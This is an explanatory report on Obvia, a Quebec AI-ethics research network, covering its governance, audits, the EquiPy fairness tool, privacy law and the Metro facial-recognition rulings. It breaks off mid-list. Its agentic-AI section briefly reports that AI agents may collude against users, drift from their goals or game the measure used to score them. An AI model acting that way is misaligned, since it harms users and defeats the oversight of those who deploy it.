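# Obvia's research on AI ethics, law, governance and democracy

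## What is Obvia, and who does its research on AI ethics, law and democracy?

Obvia, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology, is a research network based in Quebec, Canada. Its members, mostly university and college professors, study how artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital tools affect work, health, education, culture, the environment, the courts and democratic life. The Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the province's public research funder, pays for the network, and Université Laval in Quebec City manages the money. Obvia's short name comes from the French verb *obvier*, which means to head off a harm or at least soften its effects, according to the network's *Rapport annuel 2019-2020*, the report on its first year.

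### Founding and funding

Obvia's founding can reasonably be dated to either 2018 or 2019. Some of its documents, including *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the latest edition of its yearly research synthesis, give 2018. Others, such as the *Our mission* page of its website, give 2019.

In March 2018, the FRQ and Université de Montréal held a workshop on a proposed "world observatory" for the social effects of AI. Nearly a hundred people from universities, government departments, civil society and the AI sector attended, according to Gouvernement du Québec's *Québec lays the groundwork for a world observatory* (2018). In May, Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, and the province's three research funds opened a competition for proposals. A coalition led by Université Laval responded and launched the observatory on December 3, 2018,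 as announced in Université Laval's news release *International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies* (2018). The network's activity mostly began in 2019, with a cooperation agreement between Université Laval and the OECD in June, a first call for research projects that summer, and a first set of internal rules on November 27.

The FRQ renewed its support in October 2023 with $15 million for 2023 to 2028, according to *Une deuxième phase pour l'OBVIA* ("A second phase for Obvia"), a 2024 article on the university's news site, ULaval nouvelles. That is about $3 million a year to cover research teams, student scholarships, public events and coordination. Individual projects get modest sums, such as the nearly $160,000 over three years that Obvia gave each of three teams in its first call.

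*Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Saba and Langlois, 2025), a submission to the Canadian government, describes Obvia as the only publicly funded observatory in the world devoted to this subject. That claim is hard to reconcile with Obvia's annual report, which records a 2019 agreement with OTESIA, an observatory with almost the same remit that had just started up with Université Côte d'Azur, a public university in France.

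### A network of other institutions' professors

Obvia is an association without legal personality, according to its internal rules, the *Règles de régie interne* (2024). Unlike a research institute with its own staff, it does little of the work of hiring researchers, setting their topics and putting its name to their findings. Université Laval hosts the coordination centre and accounts to the funders on Obvia's behalf. Laval was originally meant to lead for five years, after which the partner institutions would take turns, according to ULaval nouvelles' *Phare de réflexion sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018) ("A beacon for thinking about artificial intelligence"). Laval still held the role in the rules of November 2024.

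Obvia's researchers keep their jobs at their own universities and colleges. To join, a researcher needs the sponsorship of a regular member and the approval of Obvia's scientific committee. Membership lasts up to two years at a time. Regular and associate members must have a doctorate and a post in higher education. In return for membership, they take part in Obvia's activities and credit it when it has contributed money or support to their work. The general director, the scientific directors and the leaders of the research groups receive no pay for those roles, only expenses. A small permanent team coordinates Obvia's work and writes some of its institutional texts.

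Obvia's membership has grown. Obvia counted more than 200 researchers in 2019–2020. Saba and Langlois put the number at over 290 in October 2025, and Nantel, Poisson and colleagues (2026), in *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics* ("Governing the use of AI in public services"), put it at over 300 in July 2026. The undated figure of "over 240" on Obvia's home page is probably out of date. All of these figures count people who have signed up, so they are little guide to how many are doing research with Obvia's money at a given moment.

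### The hubs and the people

Obvia sorts its research into seven hubs (*axes* in French): Ethics, Governance and Democracy; Law, Cyberjustice and Cybersecurity; Sustainable Health; Education and Empowerment; Industry 4.0, Work and Employment; Arts, Media and Cultural Diversity; and Digital Sobriety and Socio-Ecological Transition. Most of the work on responsible AI, regulation and the justice system comes from the first two.

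The ethics hub began with the problem of how to apply the ethical charters for AI that companies, governments and civic groups around the world had written. Allison Marchildon, a professor of philosophy and applied ethics at Université de Sherbrooke, and Bryn Williams-Jones, a professor at Université de Montréal's School of Public Health, led the hub from 2019. Emmanuelle Marceau and Hazar Haidar succeeded them, apparently in the summer of 2025. Marceau teaches philosophy at Cégep du Vieux Montréal, a public college, and also holds a post at the School of Public Health. Haidar is an assistant professor of letters and humanities at Université du Québec à Rimouski. Aliya Affdal shares responsibility with them for the ethics chapter of the 2026 synthesis.

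The law hub began with decisions that algorithms make, or help make, using personal information in areas such as insurance, health and criminal law. Its members ask whether such decisions are fair and lawful, and which laws, contracts or technical standards could govern them. In 2025 its co-leads were Vincent Gautrais and Anne-Sophie Hulin, both law professors, and Sébastien Gambs, a computer scientist at Université du Québec à Montréal. When Obvia announced his appointment, Gambs said that questions of privacy and fairness called for close cooperation between legal and technical approaches. By April 2026 the names on the law chapter were Gautrais, Gambs and Alexandre Désy.

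None of the four professors who have led the ethics hub holds a post in political science, although "democracy" is in the hub's name. Others in the network have that expertise. Hugo Loiseau, a full professor at Université de Sherbrooke's School of Applied Politics, is scientific director for collaboration with public bodies. He succeeded Steve Jacob, a political scientist at Université Laval. Karine Gentelet, a professor in the social sciences department of Université du Québec en Outaouais, holds the matching post for civil society. Loiseau and Gentelet both sit on Obvia's executive committee, which consists of the general director and seven scientific directors.

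Lyse Langlois, a professor of industrial relations at Université Laval who also headed its Institute of Applied Ethics, has been Obvia's general director since 2018. In autumn 2025 she left for a year at Korea University, and Obvia named Tania Saba interim director for that period. Saba, who teaches industrial relations at Université de Montréal, was already one of Obvia's seven scientific directors, in charge of equity, diversity and inclusion. Obvia still called Langlois general director when she attended a standards summit in Seoul in December 2025. Her year away was due to end around autumn 2026, and it is unclear whether she has since resumed the post.

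### What Obvia publishes, and how much weight it carries

The Status Report (*État de la situation*) has appeared every year since 2024. Each hub writes its own chapter, so a view in the ethics chapter is best read as the ethics hub's view. Langlois was scientific director of the 2025 edition, which also came out in English as Obvia's *Status Report on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology*, and Saba was scientific director of the 2026 edition. The reports review existing research, much of it by people outside Obvia, so a claim in them is only as reliable as its source, and the sources vary a good deal. The 2026 ethics chapter, for example, cites academic papers but also a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner, taken from a Reuters story.

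A brief (*mémoire*) is a written submission to a government consultation or a public body, in which Obvia takes positions and makes recommendations in its own name. Examples include the submission by Saba and Langlois and a July 2026 brief to the Protecteur du citoyen, Quebec's ombudsman. Lyne Nantel and Esther Poisson, two advisers on Obvia's staff, wrote the July 2026 brief, and Gentelet and Loiseau, two senior people in the network, reviewed it. This internal review is a weaker check than a journal's outside review. Briefs are the best evidence of what Obvia as an institution wants from governments, but poor evidence that its three hundred professors agree.

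The labels on Obvia's website do not always show whether a text argues for a policy or reports research findings. Obvia files the July 2026 brief, which argues for a policy, under "Research report or scientific opinion", the same heading it uses for a September 2026 study of how community non-profits adopt generative AI.

Obvia's members publish in academic journals, and its website lists many of their papers. One from 2026, by Gentelet and two co-authors in the *Canadian Journal of Communication*, is about digital justice projects by and for marginalized groups. Such papers usually offer the strongest evidence because they explain their methods and go through peer review. They are also the furthest from an official Obvia position, because the conclusions are the authors' own and Obvia may have done no more than list the paper.

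Commentaries and media interviews have only the authority of the person speaking. When Gambs discussed whether AI will kill us all on Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster, in September 2026, he spoke as an expert whom Obvia counts among its leaders, but his answer did not become Obvia's position. Reading circles need the most care when attributing views, because participants discuss a book or article that is often by an outside author, and its selection shows only that someone at Obvia thought it worth discussing.

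### The Montreal Declaration

Many of these texts draw on the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ten ethical principles that people and organizations can choose to adopt. It is soft law, meaning that it is intended to guide conduct but is not legally binding. The principles are well-being, respect for autonomy, protection of privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, inclusion of diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development.

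The Declaration is a separate initiative that Obvia adopted as a guide. At the launch in 2018, Langlois told ULaval nouvelles that the text would inform the observatory's thinking and research. About a year later, Obvia made a firmer commitment, calling the Declaration its "ethical charter" in its first annual report. During that year, the ethics hub also reviewed the literature on how to put the principles into practice. The Declaration was still in use in July 2026, when Nantel and colleagues invoked equity, privacy, democratic participation, responsibility and prudence in assessing AI in public services.

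Obvia's tie to the Declaration is looser than the word "charter" suggests. The mission statement in the 2024 rules does not mention the Declaration, and researchers do not have to endorse it to become members. The Declaration works as a shared vocabulary, but its terms are general enough that two members could both appeal to "prudence" and disagree about whether a ministry should buy a given system.

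### Public money and the claim to independence

Obvia regularly describes its research as independent, and its funding and rules support this claim as far as the technology industry is concerned. Its core funding is public. A research centre whose primary mission is to develop AI cannot become an institutional member, and nobody whose main activity is research to develop AI or digital technology may sit on the scientific committee. But Obvia is not fully separate from industry. It counts companies among its partners and has a directorate for working with industry. It held its first symposium in 2020 with the FRQ and a research arm of the video game company Ubisoft, and Saba's university chair is named after the bank BMO.

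Obvia's independence from the Quebec government is harder to judge. The FRQ's grant letter overrides Obvia's internal rules wherever the two conflict. If the grant ends, the association must stop using the name "Obvia" unless Université Laval agrees otherwise in writing. The FRQ may also send an observer to the eleven-member steering committee, which approves budgets and appoints the directors and hub leaders. The partner representatives that Obvia announced for the committee's 2024–2028 term included the head of BAnQ, Quebec's national library and archives, and the director in charge of AI at the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, a government advisory council. When Obvia presented its new programme in January 2024, the economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, praised it for the help it would give public decision-makers on AI governance, ULaval nouvelles reported.

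Some protections limit the effects of this dependence. The FRQ's observer has no vote. Universities pay the professors' salaries, so a researcher who displeases a ministry risks, at most, a project grant and an unpaid title. On balance, the dependence seems to affect whether Obvia survives and which themes it can afford to pursue much more than what individual members conclude.

Commissioned work brings the network closer to government than the grant does. From November 2019, Obvia's researchers helped the Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor, the department that oversees Quebec's public administration, prepare a strategy for introducing AI there. They supplied research notes, case studies and recommendations. The government's strategy for 2021 to 2026 followed. Nantel and colleagues open their 2026 brief with that strategy, then warn that the risks are real and that efficiency alone is too narrow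 a test. Obvia was evidently free to criticize a policy it had helped prepare, but it was not an outside critic, and the same question about its independence arises with any of its reports that a public body has paid for.

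## How does Obvia propose to turn ethical principles into accountability?

Members of Obvia's ethics hub argued in the 2025 Status Report that principles are useful for naming the problems AI raises but much less useful for settling them. Their example was health care, where hospitals and ministries already had plenty of principles to consult. Britain's health department, for instance, asks that commercial agreements on AI in health be transparent, clearly communicated and consistent with public trust. In the hub's view, the difficulty starts when someone has to apply such a rule to a particular tool in a particular clinic.

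### Autonomy as a test case

Autonomy, the patient's right to make informed choices about care, is one of the four classical principles of bioethics, along with beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Doctors usually respect it by asking for consent, but that may not work with the kind of tool Obvia's ethics hub describes, which transcribes medical consultations. Such a tool could steer a doctor towards a certain drug, and its owner could sell the clinical data to be matched with pharmaceutical marketing databases. Patients and doctors do not always know what the tool collects, how long the company keeps it, or why. The hub wants both groups to be fully informed and free to refuse, but says that consent alone will not protect them and that regulators have to oversee the tools.

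The hub cites a deeper objection to the principle of autonomy itself. Mhlambi and Tiribelli argued in 2023 that the usual idea of autonomy may miss AI harms that are rooted in colonization and fall on people who are already marginalized. They suggest drawing on two other sources. Relational autonomy, from feminist moral philosophy, holds that a person's ability to choose depends on relationships and social conditions. Ubuntu ethics, an African tradition, holds that people become persons through their ties to others. On either view, besides getting a signed consent form, a hospital would have to ask whether the patient could realistically go elsewhere and how selling the data might affect the patient's community.

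These alternatives count a wider range of harms, which seems right. But they do not specify which supplier a hospital should reject, so the hub's criticism of general principles applies to them too. The hub mentions them in one sentence, without working through a decision they would change.

The hub also does not think that a machine could apply the four principles. It imagines a hospital ethics committee that relies on an AI adviser trained on them, and worries that the adviser would apply them too rigidly. If the advice were wrong, it is unclear whether the clinician, the ethicist or the machine would be responsible. The hub proposes keeping people involved in every decision, but this does not settle which of them should be held responsible for a mistake.

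Some of the hub's doubts are about whether to use a tool at all. It suggests that if patients and doctors are not getting along, paying doctors for longer consultations might do more good than a chatbot. Consulting an ethical framework only after buying the chatbot will not lead a hospital to consider that option.

In her introduction to the same report, Langlois warned more broadly that without common guidelines, training, institutions and ways of holding people to account, ethical frameworks may become symbolic, or "merely cosmetic for problematic practices". Obvia's ethics hub also wants training for health professionals, researchers and bioethics students. Training is probably the easiest item on Langlois's list to supply, but it is also the least able to stop an organization from doing what it wants.

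Z-Inspection is one attempt to assess, case by case, whether an AI system is trustworthy at different stages of its life. According to Obvia's *New Partnership with Z-Inspection®*, several researchers from the ethics hub take part in the process, and Langlois sits on its advisory board. Participants write scenarios of how people and the technology would interact, then look for ethical concerns and tensions in them. Working from specific scenarios answers the complaint that principles are too general. The process seems closer to structured deliberation than to a pass-or-fail test.

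### Agents and the problem of responsibility

In 2026 Obvia's ethics hub turned from health care to agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and carries out sequences of actions with limited supervision. Besides answering a request as a generative tool does, an agent can change a setting or send out information. The hub warns that one such action can set off a chain of others that people struggle to control. This weakens the usual ways of assigning responsibility.

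In a hypothetical hospital, a doctor who follows a chatbot's bad suggestion has still chosen to follow it. If an AI agent reschedules a patient's treatment by itself, the blame could fall on the developer, the hospital, the employee who wrote the instruction or the one who should have been monitoring the agent. Each can truthfully say that they did not choose that action. Responsibility is even harder to assign when several agents work together, because they may work at cross purposes, collude against their users' interests, or behave in ways that no designer foresaw.

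The hub adds to the confusion by defining agentic AI as pursuing objectives that it sets for itself, then describing the central risk on the next page as a mismatch between human values and the objectives *assigned* to the system. The hub probably means that people assign an overall goal and the agent works out the intermediate ones. That reading fits the evidence it cites on reward manipulation, where an agent maximizes the measure used to score it without doing what its designers intended. But the hub never draws this distinction, and accountability depends on it. A regulator can ask a company why it assigned a particular goal and how it checked the results, but that inquiry is much harder if the system really chose its own goal. The hub cites specialists who want clearer definitions of "agency" and "autonomy" for similar reasons.

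Obvia's ethics hub sees two main positions in the debate over agentic AI. Optimists regard it as a natural and desirable step, and point to higher productivity, the automation of complex tasks, and discoveries in medicine and science. Those who favour precaution worry about systems drifting from their original goals, about amplified bias and manipulated information, and in the long run about threats to human existence. Some of them would rather build AI whose behaviour people can check, interpret and modify.

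Their main example is "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and his colleagues. This non-agentic system would explain the world instead of acting on it, have no objectives of its own, and state how uncertain it was about its answers. Researchers could use it as an assistant and to monitor riskier autonomous systems. Bengio and his colleagues reason that much of the danger comes from capable systems pursuing goals, so designers should leave the goals out.

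The hub presents the proposal sympathetically and raises no objections, although at least two seem important. First, many of the gains optimists expect come from handing whole tasks to machines, so a system that only explains lacks much of what customers want. Second, an explanation can still do harm once a person or another program acts on it. In related remarks the hub quotes, Bengio said that a system does not need access to passwords to defeat security, because it may be able to persuade someone to reveal them. A system that only talks could in principle do the same.

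In the chapter, Obvia's ethics hub asks whether there should be moratoria, or capability thresholds beyond which nobody should develop or deploy certain agents. It also asks whether continued deployment is justifiable at all, and what say citizens should have. It answers none of these questions, so the chapter is not a call for a moratorium. A threshold would need somebody to define the capability, measure it and enforce the limit, and the hub does not say who.

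Its firm recommendations are more conventional: clear rules, control mechanisms, traceable actions, independent audits and penalties for breaking the rules. It presents these as conditions for developing agentic AI responsibly.

### What AI audits lack

An AI audit examines an AI system, or claims about it, against stated criteria. The hub's 2026 chapter calls for independent audits but doesn't specify who would conduct them or what would count as failing. It mentions AGENTSAFE, an outside proposal for auditing agents throughout their life cycle. Repeated checks make sense because, according to the hub, these systems keep taking in new data and adjusting what they do.

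Financial auditing is an obvious model because its details have been worked out since the nineteenth century. In *Audit*, an entry for a dictionary of norms, Dermarkar (2024), a professor at the business school HEC Montréal, explains why auditing exists. Investors hand money to managers who know far more about the company and whose work is hard for investors to check. An independent auditor reduces that gap in knowledge by examining the accounts. Britain made such audits compulsory for some companies in 1844.

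With AI, auditors have much more to examine. An OECD description of algorithm audits lists the data, the model and how developers built the system. But the International Panel on the Information Environment reports that AI audits have multiplied without a consistent standard, and it has produced a global framework to help provide one.

| | Financial audit | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers, and to whom | Managers, to investors | Unsettled: perhaps the developer, perhaps the organization using the system |
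| What the auditor examines | Financial statements | Training data, inputs and outputs; the model's objectives and parameters; design decisions and documentation |
| Criteria | Accounting standards | No consistent standard |
| What the auditor delivers | An opinion meant to increase confidence in the statements | Errors and weaknesses, with recommendations |

The lack of criteria seems to be the most serious difference between AI auditing and financial auditing. A financial auditor who finds a misstatement can point to the accounting rule it breaks. An AI auditor can give a company a long list of weaknesses, and the company can reply that it never promised otherwise. This is a reason to audit narrow claims that the company has published in advance, such as a maximum gap between two groups' scores, although harms outside those claims then go unexamined.

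Limited access to information also makes audits difficult. In 2025 Obvia's law hub described European rules under which companies with high-risk systems would have to satisfy an external auditor without disclosing customer data or trade secrets, such as how they trained a model. Those secrets include some of what the OECD expects auditors to examine. An auditor who cannot see the training data may have to rely partly on the company's own account.

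Auditors' independence is hard to secure even in a mature profession. Dermarkar describes a long-standing conflict between auditors' duty to investors and their interest in selling services to the companies they audit. During the financial crisis of 2007–2008, banks failed within months of receiving clean audit opinions. AI auditors could face the same conflict, because in the OECD description they give recommendations while a system is still being designed. An auditor who helped shape a system and later evaluates it is partly assessing their own work.

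Even so, financial auditors can be held to a standard. Dermarkar quotes an account of a US court awarding $625.3 million against the accounting firm PwC, which had failed to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank. A court would probably struggle to make a comparable award against an AI auditor while nobody agrees on what a competent AI audit involves.

### EquiPy, a tool for equalizing scores

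Fairness between groups is one area where researchers can state an exact criterion. The 2026 ethics chapter lists five members' tools for responsible AI, including a course, a podcast and a study of automated decisions in immigration. The most technical is EquiPy, a free software package from a team that includes Arthur Charpentier, a professor at Université du Québec à Montréal. It is the team's academic work, not an Obvia standard, although its first author, Agathe Fernandes Machado, received funding from Obvia.

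Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025), in *EquiPy*, aim for demographic parity: the scores that a model gives should have the same distribution in every group. Simply hiding a person's sex or ethnicity from the model does not achieve this, because the model can infer it from other information. EquiPy instead leaves the model alone and adjusts its scores afterwards, using this formula:

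$$f_B(x,a)=\left(\sum_{a'} p_{a'}\,Q_{a'}\right)\Big(F_a\big(f^*(x,a)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f^*(x,a)$ is the original score of a person with characteristics $x$ in group $a$. The function $F_a$ converts that score into a rank, the share of the person's own group with the same score or lower. For each group $a'$, the function $Q_{a'}$ then finds the score at that rank. The new score, $f_B$, is the average of those scores, weighted by each group's share of the population, $p_{a'}$. Two people with the same rank in different groups therefore receive the same new score.

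The common distribution, called a Wasserstein barycenter, satisfies demographic parity while changing the original scores as little as possible, as measured by squared distance. This minimizes the loss of accuracy.

The paper includes a small example with eight people, four in each group, so each group has a weight of one half. Applying the formula by hand to their scores gives:

| Rank within own group | Group A | Group B | New score for both |
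|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.065 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Highest | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The average score was about 0.60 in group A and 0.41 in group B, and is now about 0.50 in both. The software also scores new people by interpolating between ranks, so someone new in group A with an original score of 0.16 gets 0.271.

In a larger test with US census data, Fernandes Machado and colleagues predicted people's incomes and corrected the predictions for ethnicity. Their measure of unfairness, the largest distance between one group's scores and everyone's, fell from 0.437 to 0.047. The prediction error rose only from 0.544 to 0.552, though results may differ on other datasets.

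### What equal scores leave out

In the example with eight people, one person in each group started with a score of 0.50. The method lowers the score to 0.34 for the person in group A and raises it to 0.70 for the person in group B, solely because of their group. Two people in group A both started at 0.90. The software breaks such ties by adding a tiny random amount to scores, so chance decides which of them gets the higher result. This randomness is a much smaller problem in large samples with few ties, but the difference between groups remains because the method works by adjusting scores according to group.

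Correcting for one characteristic may also do little for another. In the census test, correcting for ethnicity barely reduced the unfairness between men and women, from 0.347 to 0.338. Fernandes Machado and colleagues note that in some cases it can make other gaps worse. EquiPy can correct for several characteristics in turn, and doing so for ethnicity and sex cut the combined measure from 0.783 to 0.106. But that measure adds up the gap for each characteristic separately, so it could be zero even if women in one ethnic group had lower scores than everyone else, provided that other subgroups balanced them out. Organizations often have no data on ethnicity, and without it they cannot check for unfairness between ethnic groups.

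EquiPy's largest omission is that it does not check whether the scores are right. It does not require data on people's actual outcomes, which makes it easy to add to an existing system but means it cannot guarantee that the system makes mistakes equally often in each group.

A lending policy that is fair by one measure can be unfair by another. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A bank with perfect foresight could lend to exactly those 90 people. It would make no mistakes, but it would approve 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. To equalize the approval rates with the same number of loans, it would have to approve 45 people in each group. It would then refuse at least 15 people in the first group who would have repaid, and lend to at least 15 in the second who would not.

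Equal approval rates may be preferable for good reasons, for example if past discrimination explains why fewer people in the second group can repay. Preferring them for such a reason is a judgement about justice, which the choice of metric can hide. Fernandes Machado and colleagues justify choosing demographic parity mostly on practical grounds. It works for both yes-or-no and numerical predictions, whereas some common alternatives do not carry over directly to numerical ones.

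Obvia's law hub warned in 2025 that where standards are vague or missing, a firm could "game the system" by picking the fairness metric that suits it best. In the example, a bank that wanted to avoid risky loans would report its error rates, while one that wanted good publicity might report its approval rates, and both reports would be accurate. Gambs, one of the law hub's leaders, had already worked on this problem as a co-author of a 2019 paper on "fairwashing" that the EquiPy team cites.

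A company that has settled on one metric can still choose how much unfairness to correct. In EquiPy, the setting $\varepsilon$ controls how much of the original unfairness remains, from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no change). A company that set it to 0.9 could truthfully say it had corrected its scores for bias, even though 90% of the measured gap remained. An audit of that claim would mean little unless the company had published the metric, the groups and the value of $\varepsilon$ beforehand.

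## What does Obvia say about regulating AI, privacy law and the justice system?

Few companies will publish a fairness metric in advance unless required to. The law hub's chapters in Obvia's Status Report mainly discuss who should impose such requirements and through what kind of rule. The 2026 edition divides regulation into three questions: what to regulate, who regulates and how. It ties what to regulate to values, because political and economic priorities shape the content of rules. Who regulates is a question of institutions and their powers. How they regulate is a question of norms, which range from statutes to non-binding advice.

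The hub considers these questions permanent but thinks the answers shifted in 2025, largely because of the new US presidency. Policy became more openly favourable to the big platforms, regulators came under pressure to hold back, and soft law became more prominent relative to legislation. As a Canadian example, the hub cites the federal government's 2025 AI strategy, which it reads as implying that technical standards alone are enough to govern conduct. It calls such standards indispensable, but only within a wider framework that includes laws.

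### From statute to company paperwork

The hub's most useful idea is "dual delegation", a term it used in 2025. A legislature passes a law that sets a broad duty and leaves the detail to technical standards written by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Those standards then refer to documents that each company writes for itself.

Obvia's law hub says that law "is becoming individualized", with companies setting some of the rules that bind them. For example, a statute might require hiring software to be accurate without saying how accurate. Under a standard, the company might then have to choose an accuracy target suited to its purpose and record it. If it wrote "85%" in an internal policy, it would be bound by a figure it chose rather than one set by Parliament. The hub sees this pattern even in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses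 of facial recognition outright but more often requires companies to demonstrate diligence.

The hub objects that standards bodies draft behind closed doors, do not represent everyone affected, and often make readers pay to see the result. In 2026 it added that industry alone controls the drafting. It also thinks that large companies may cope with delegation but smaller ones will struggle. It says that more and more laws require internal policies on data, and that many organizations do not know how to write one or whom to ask.

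The hub still concedes that delegation is necessary because AI is complex, technical and international, and changes faster than legislatures can amend laws. ISO has long done useful work in technical fields, and companies want to know which practices regulators will accept as sufficient. But the hub cautions that it may not be possible to regulate AI "like electrical wiring". Unlike wiring standards, which mostly settle technical matters, standards on fairness or privacy also affect people's rights.

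A government could meet some of these objections by paying to make standards free to read and insisting on published drafts. Industry influence is harder to reduce because drafting takes years of expert time, which companies can fund and most community groups cannot. The hub responds that researchers should stop ignoring standards and help write them. It also wants practical templates, ideally built into software, that organizations could adapt. These would help small firms more than another set of principles, though each firm would still have to fill in its own answers.

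### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually for a limited time and with some rules relaxed. The AI Act promotes sandboxes, but in 2025 Obvia's law hub objected that there was little data on whether they work or how they should be organized to succeed. A year later the hub still found little evidence that they work, and just as little that older methods should be dropped. It compared current regulation to adolescence, with governments trying things out without knowing what succeeds.

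The hub doubts this fashionable tool but cites no evaluation of a sandbox in either year, so it has not shown that sandboxes fail. Showing whether they protect the public would be hard, because a researcher would need to compare the harm done by products that went through a sandbox with the harm done by similar products that did not. Counting the participating firms, or the money they later raised, would show only that companies like sandboxes.

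The hub proposes to measure which regulatory methods work best and to compare jurisdictions, including Britain as a possible middle way between Europe and the United States. In the meantime, it defends lawyers' habit of starting from an existing statute or earlier rulings, which it considers a useful form of caution.

### Law 25 and the "Quebec effect"

Law 25 is the hub's main example of strong legislation in Quebec. It amended the province's privacy laws in 2021 and took effect in stages from September 2022. Three of its rules matter most for AI in private companies.

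- **Privacy impact assessments.** A company must assess the privacy risks of any project to acquire, develop or overhaul an information system that handles personal information. The depth of the assessment depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it there is and what the company wants it for.
- **Profiling.** This means using personal information to assess someone's characteristics, such as their work performance, health, finances or behaviour. A company that collects information with technology able to profile people must tell them so beforehand, and tell them how to activate that function.
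- **Automated decisions.** A company that makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated processing must tell them. On request, it must give the information it used and the main reasons for the decision. The person must also have a chance to put their case to an employee who can review it.

The word "exclusively" limits the last rule considerably. An applicant can ask for reasons under this rule if software refuses a loan by itself, but the lender can argue that the rule does not apply if an employee approves the software's refusals, even if the employee approves every one.

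In 2025 Obvia's law hub noted that some people consider Law 25 stricter than European law on impact assessments and anonymization, but acknowledged that few small and medium-sized businesses comply with it. Gowling WLG's *CAI strengthens its oversight of biometrics and SINs* describes a case of non-compliance. Two people complained that a rental management company, Gestion immobilière Vesta, had asked for their social insurance numbers. Quebec's privacy regulator also checked the company's websites and found that they didn't name a privacy officer and that the company hadn't set up the governance policies Law 25 requires. It gave the company 30 days to adopt such policies.

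The hub says Law 25 has had a "Quebec effect", in which "some companies" implicitly apply its rules across Canada. The term is modelled on the "Brussels effect", the spread of European rules to companies elsewhere. The mechanism is plausible, since one national system can be cheaper to run than a separate one for Quebec. But the hub doesn't say how many companies do this, and it considers the effect weaker than the European one, which researchers have quantified.

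### The Metro case

Metro is a grocery and pharmacy company with 999 food stores in Quebec and Ontario. In September 2024 it told the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), that it planned to test facial recognition as a way to combat shoplifting and fraud. Cameras would film everyone entering or leaving the chosen stores. Software would convert each face into a numerical representation and compare it with a database of adults police had dealt with over earlier incidents in Metro's stores. A match would alert the store's managers.

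The case turned on an older statute than Law 25, Quebec's information technology framework act. Article 44 of that act forbids anyone to require that a person's identity be verified or confirmed with biometrics, meaning measurements of the body, without that person's express consent. Metro did not plan to ask for consent. It gave the regulator three main reasons why it did not have to:

1. Picking a face out of a crowd is identification, which differs from verifying or confirming who somebody is.
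2. Article 44 applies only if the capture of biometrics and the identity check happen together. In Metro's system the software captures the measurements at one stage and compares them at another.
3. Metro already had the video, and privacy law allows a company to reuse information for compatible purposes or to prevent fraud.

The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2025) rejected all three in February 2025. It held that comparing one face with many is a way of verifying identity, and that privacy statutes should be read broadly because they protect a fundamental right. Treating the stages of the process separately would make article 44 meaningless, since a fingerprint lock also captures a print first and compares it later. The Commission considered extracting measurements from a picture of a face to be a new collection rather than a reuse, because the measurements and the picture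 are different information. It also found the system effectively mandatory, because customers who objected could avoid it only by staying out of the store. The Commission prohibited Metro from putting the database into service.

That year, Obvia's law hub cited the case as an example of a trade-off between competing values, where the answer "calls for prudence". This describes the 2025 decision poorly. Metro had asked the Commission to weigh customers' privacy against the safety of staff and the public. The Commission replied that this was not the test at that stage, and asked instead whether the law required consent and whether Metro would obtain it.

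In a second decision, on April 1, 2026, the CAI considered whether Metro needed to collect the data at all. It concluded that the collection was necessary and that its benefits outweighed the intrusion. According to National Law Review's *The CAI’s Facial Recognition Ruling* (2026), Metro documented about C$30 million in losses from external theft in 2024 and showed that it had already tried less intrusive measures. Metro limited the pilot to ten stores, promised to keep no biometric template of customers who did not match, and capped storage at eighteen months. It must report every six months for two years, including on false matches and bias.

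The CAI reached this conclusion despite weak evidence that the systems worked. One supplier said he "had no idea" how his product created facial signatures, because he only resold it. Another could not give error rates, which matter when a store scans everyone. Suppose 20,000 people enter the ten stores in a day and 20 of them are in the database. A system that recognizes all 20 but wrongly matches one in a thousand of the others would produce about 20 false alerts, so about half of all alerts would be wrong.

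The first decision's ban for lack of consent still stands despite the second decision, while Metro challenges it at the Court of Québec, National Law Review reported in July 2026. The challenge probably matters more than the finding of necessity, because Metro's representative had told the regulator that getting express consent from suspects was impossible. If the court agrees with the CAI about article 44, the consent rule will in practice prohibit shoplifting watch lists of this kind, however well a retailer documents its losses.

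The CAI now wants to abolish some appeals to the Court of Québec, according to Vernier (2026), *La CAI veut supprimer l’appel à la Cour du Québec* ("The CAI wants to abolish the appeal to the Court of Québec"). The proposal, one of 74 recommendations in the CAI's five-year report, concerns decisions by its adjudicative section. It would probably not affect Metro, because the Metro rulings came from the CAI's oversight section.

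### A framework law that Quebec has not passed

Neither Law 25 nor article 44 is a general law on AI. The federal government tried to pass one as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The government now seems to be approaching AI through online safety and privacy law instead. In July 2026 it intended to create a digital regulator that would enforce rules in both areas, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Un nouveau organisme chapeautera la nouvelle législation sur le numérique* (2026) ("A new body will oversee the new digital legislation"). Droit-inc's *Réformes majeures aux lois fédérales régissant la protection de la vie privée* (2026) ("Major reforms to federal privacy laws") describes changes that also cover AI chatbots.

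Quebec had begun its own discussion in April 2023, when the government asked its innovation council to study how to govern AI. The council consulted nearly 250 experts, collected more than 420 responses to a public questionnaire and held a forum for nearly 1,500 people, according to the Conseil de l’innovation du Québec's *Prêt pour l’IA* (2024) ("Ready for AI"). The detailed legal proposals are in a working group's report, the Conseil de l’innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l’intelligence artificielle* ("The governance framework for artificial intelligence"). The group recommended:

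- a framework law that would ban some uses of AI, set conditions for those with significant risks and only general conditions for the rest;
- an independent body able to inspect organizations, handle complaints and impose penalties;
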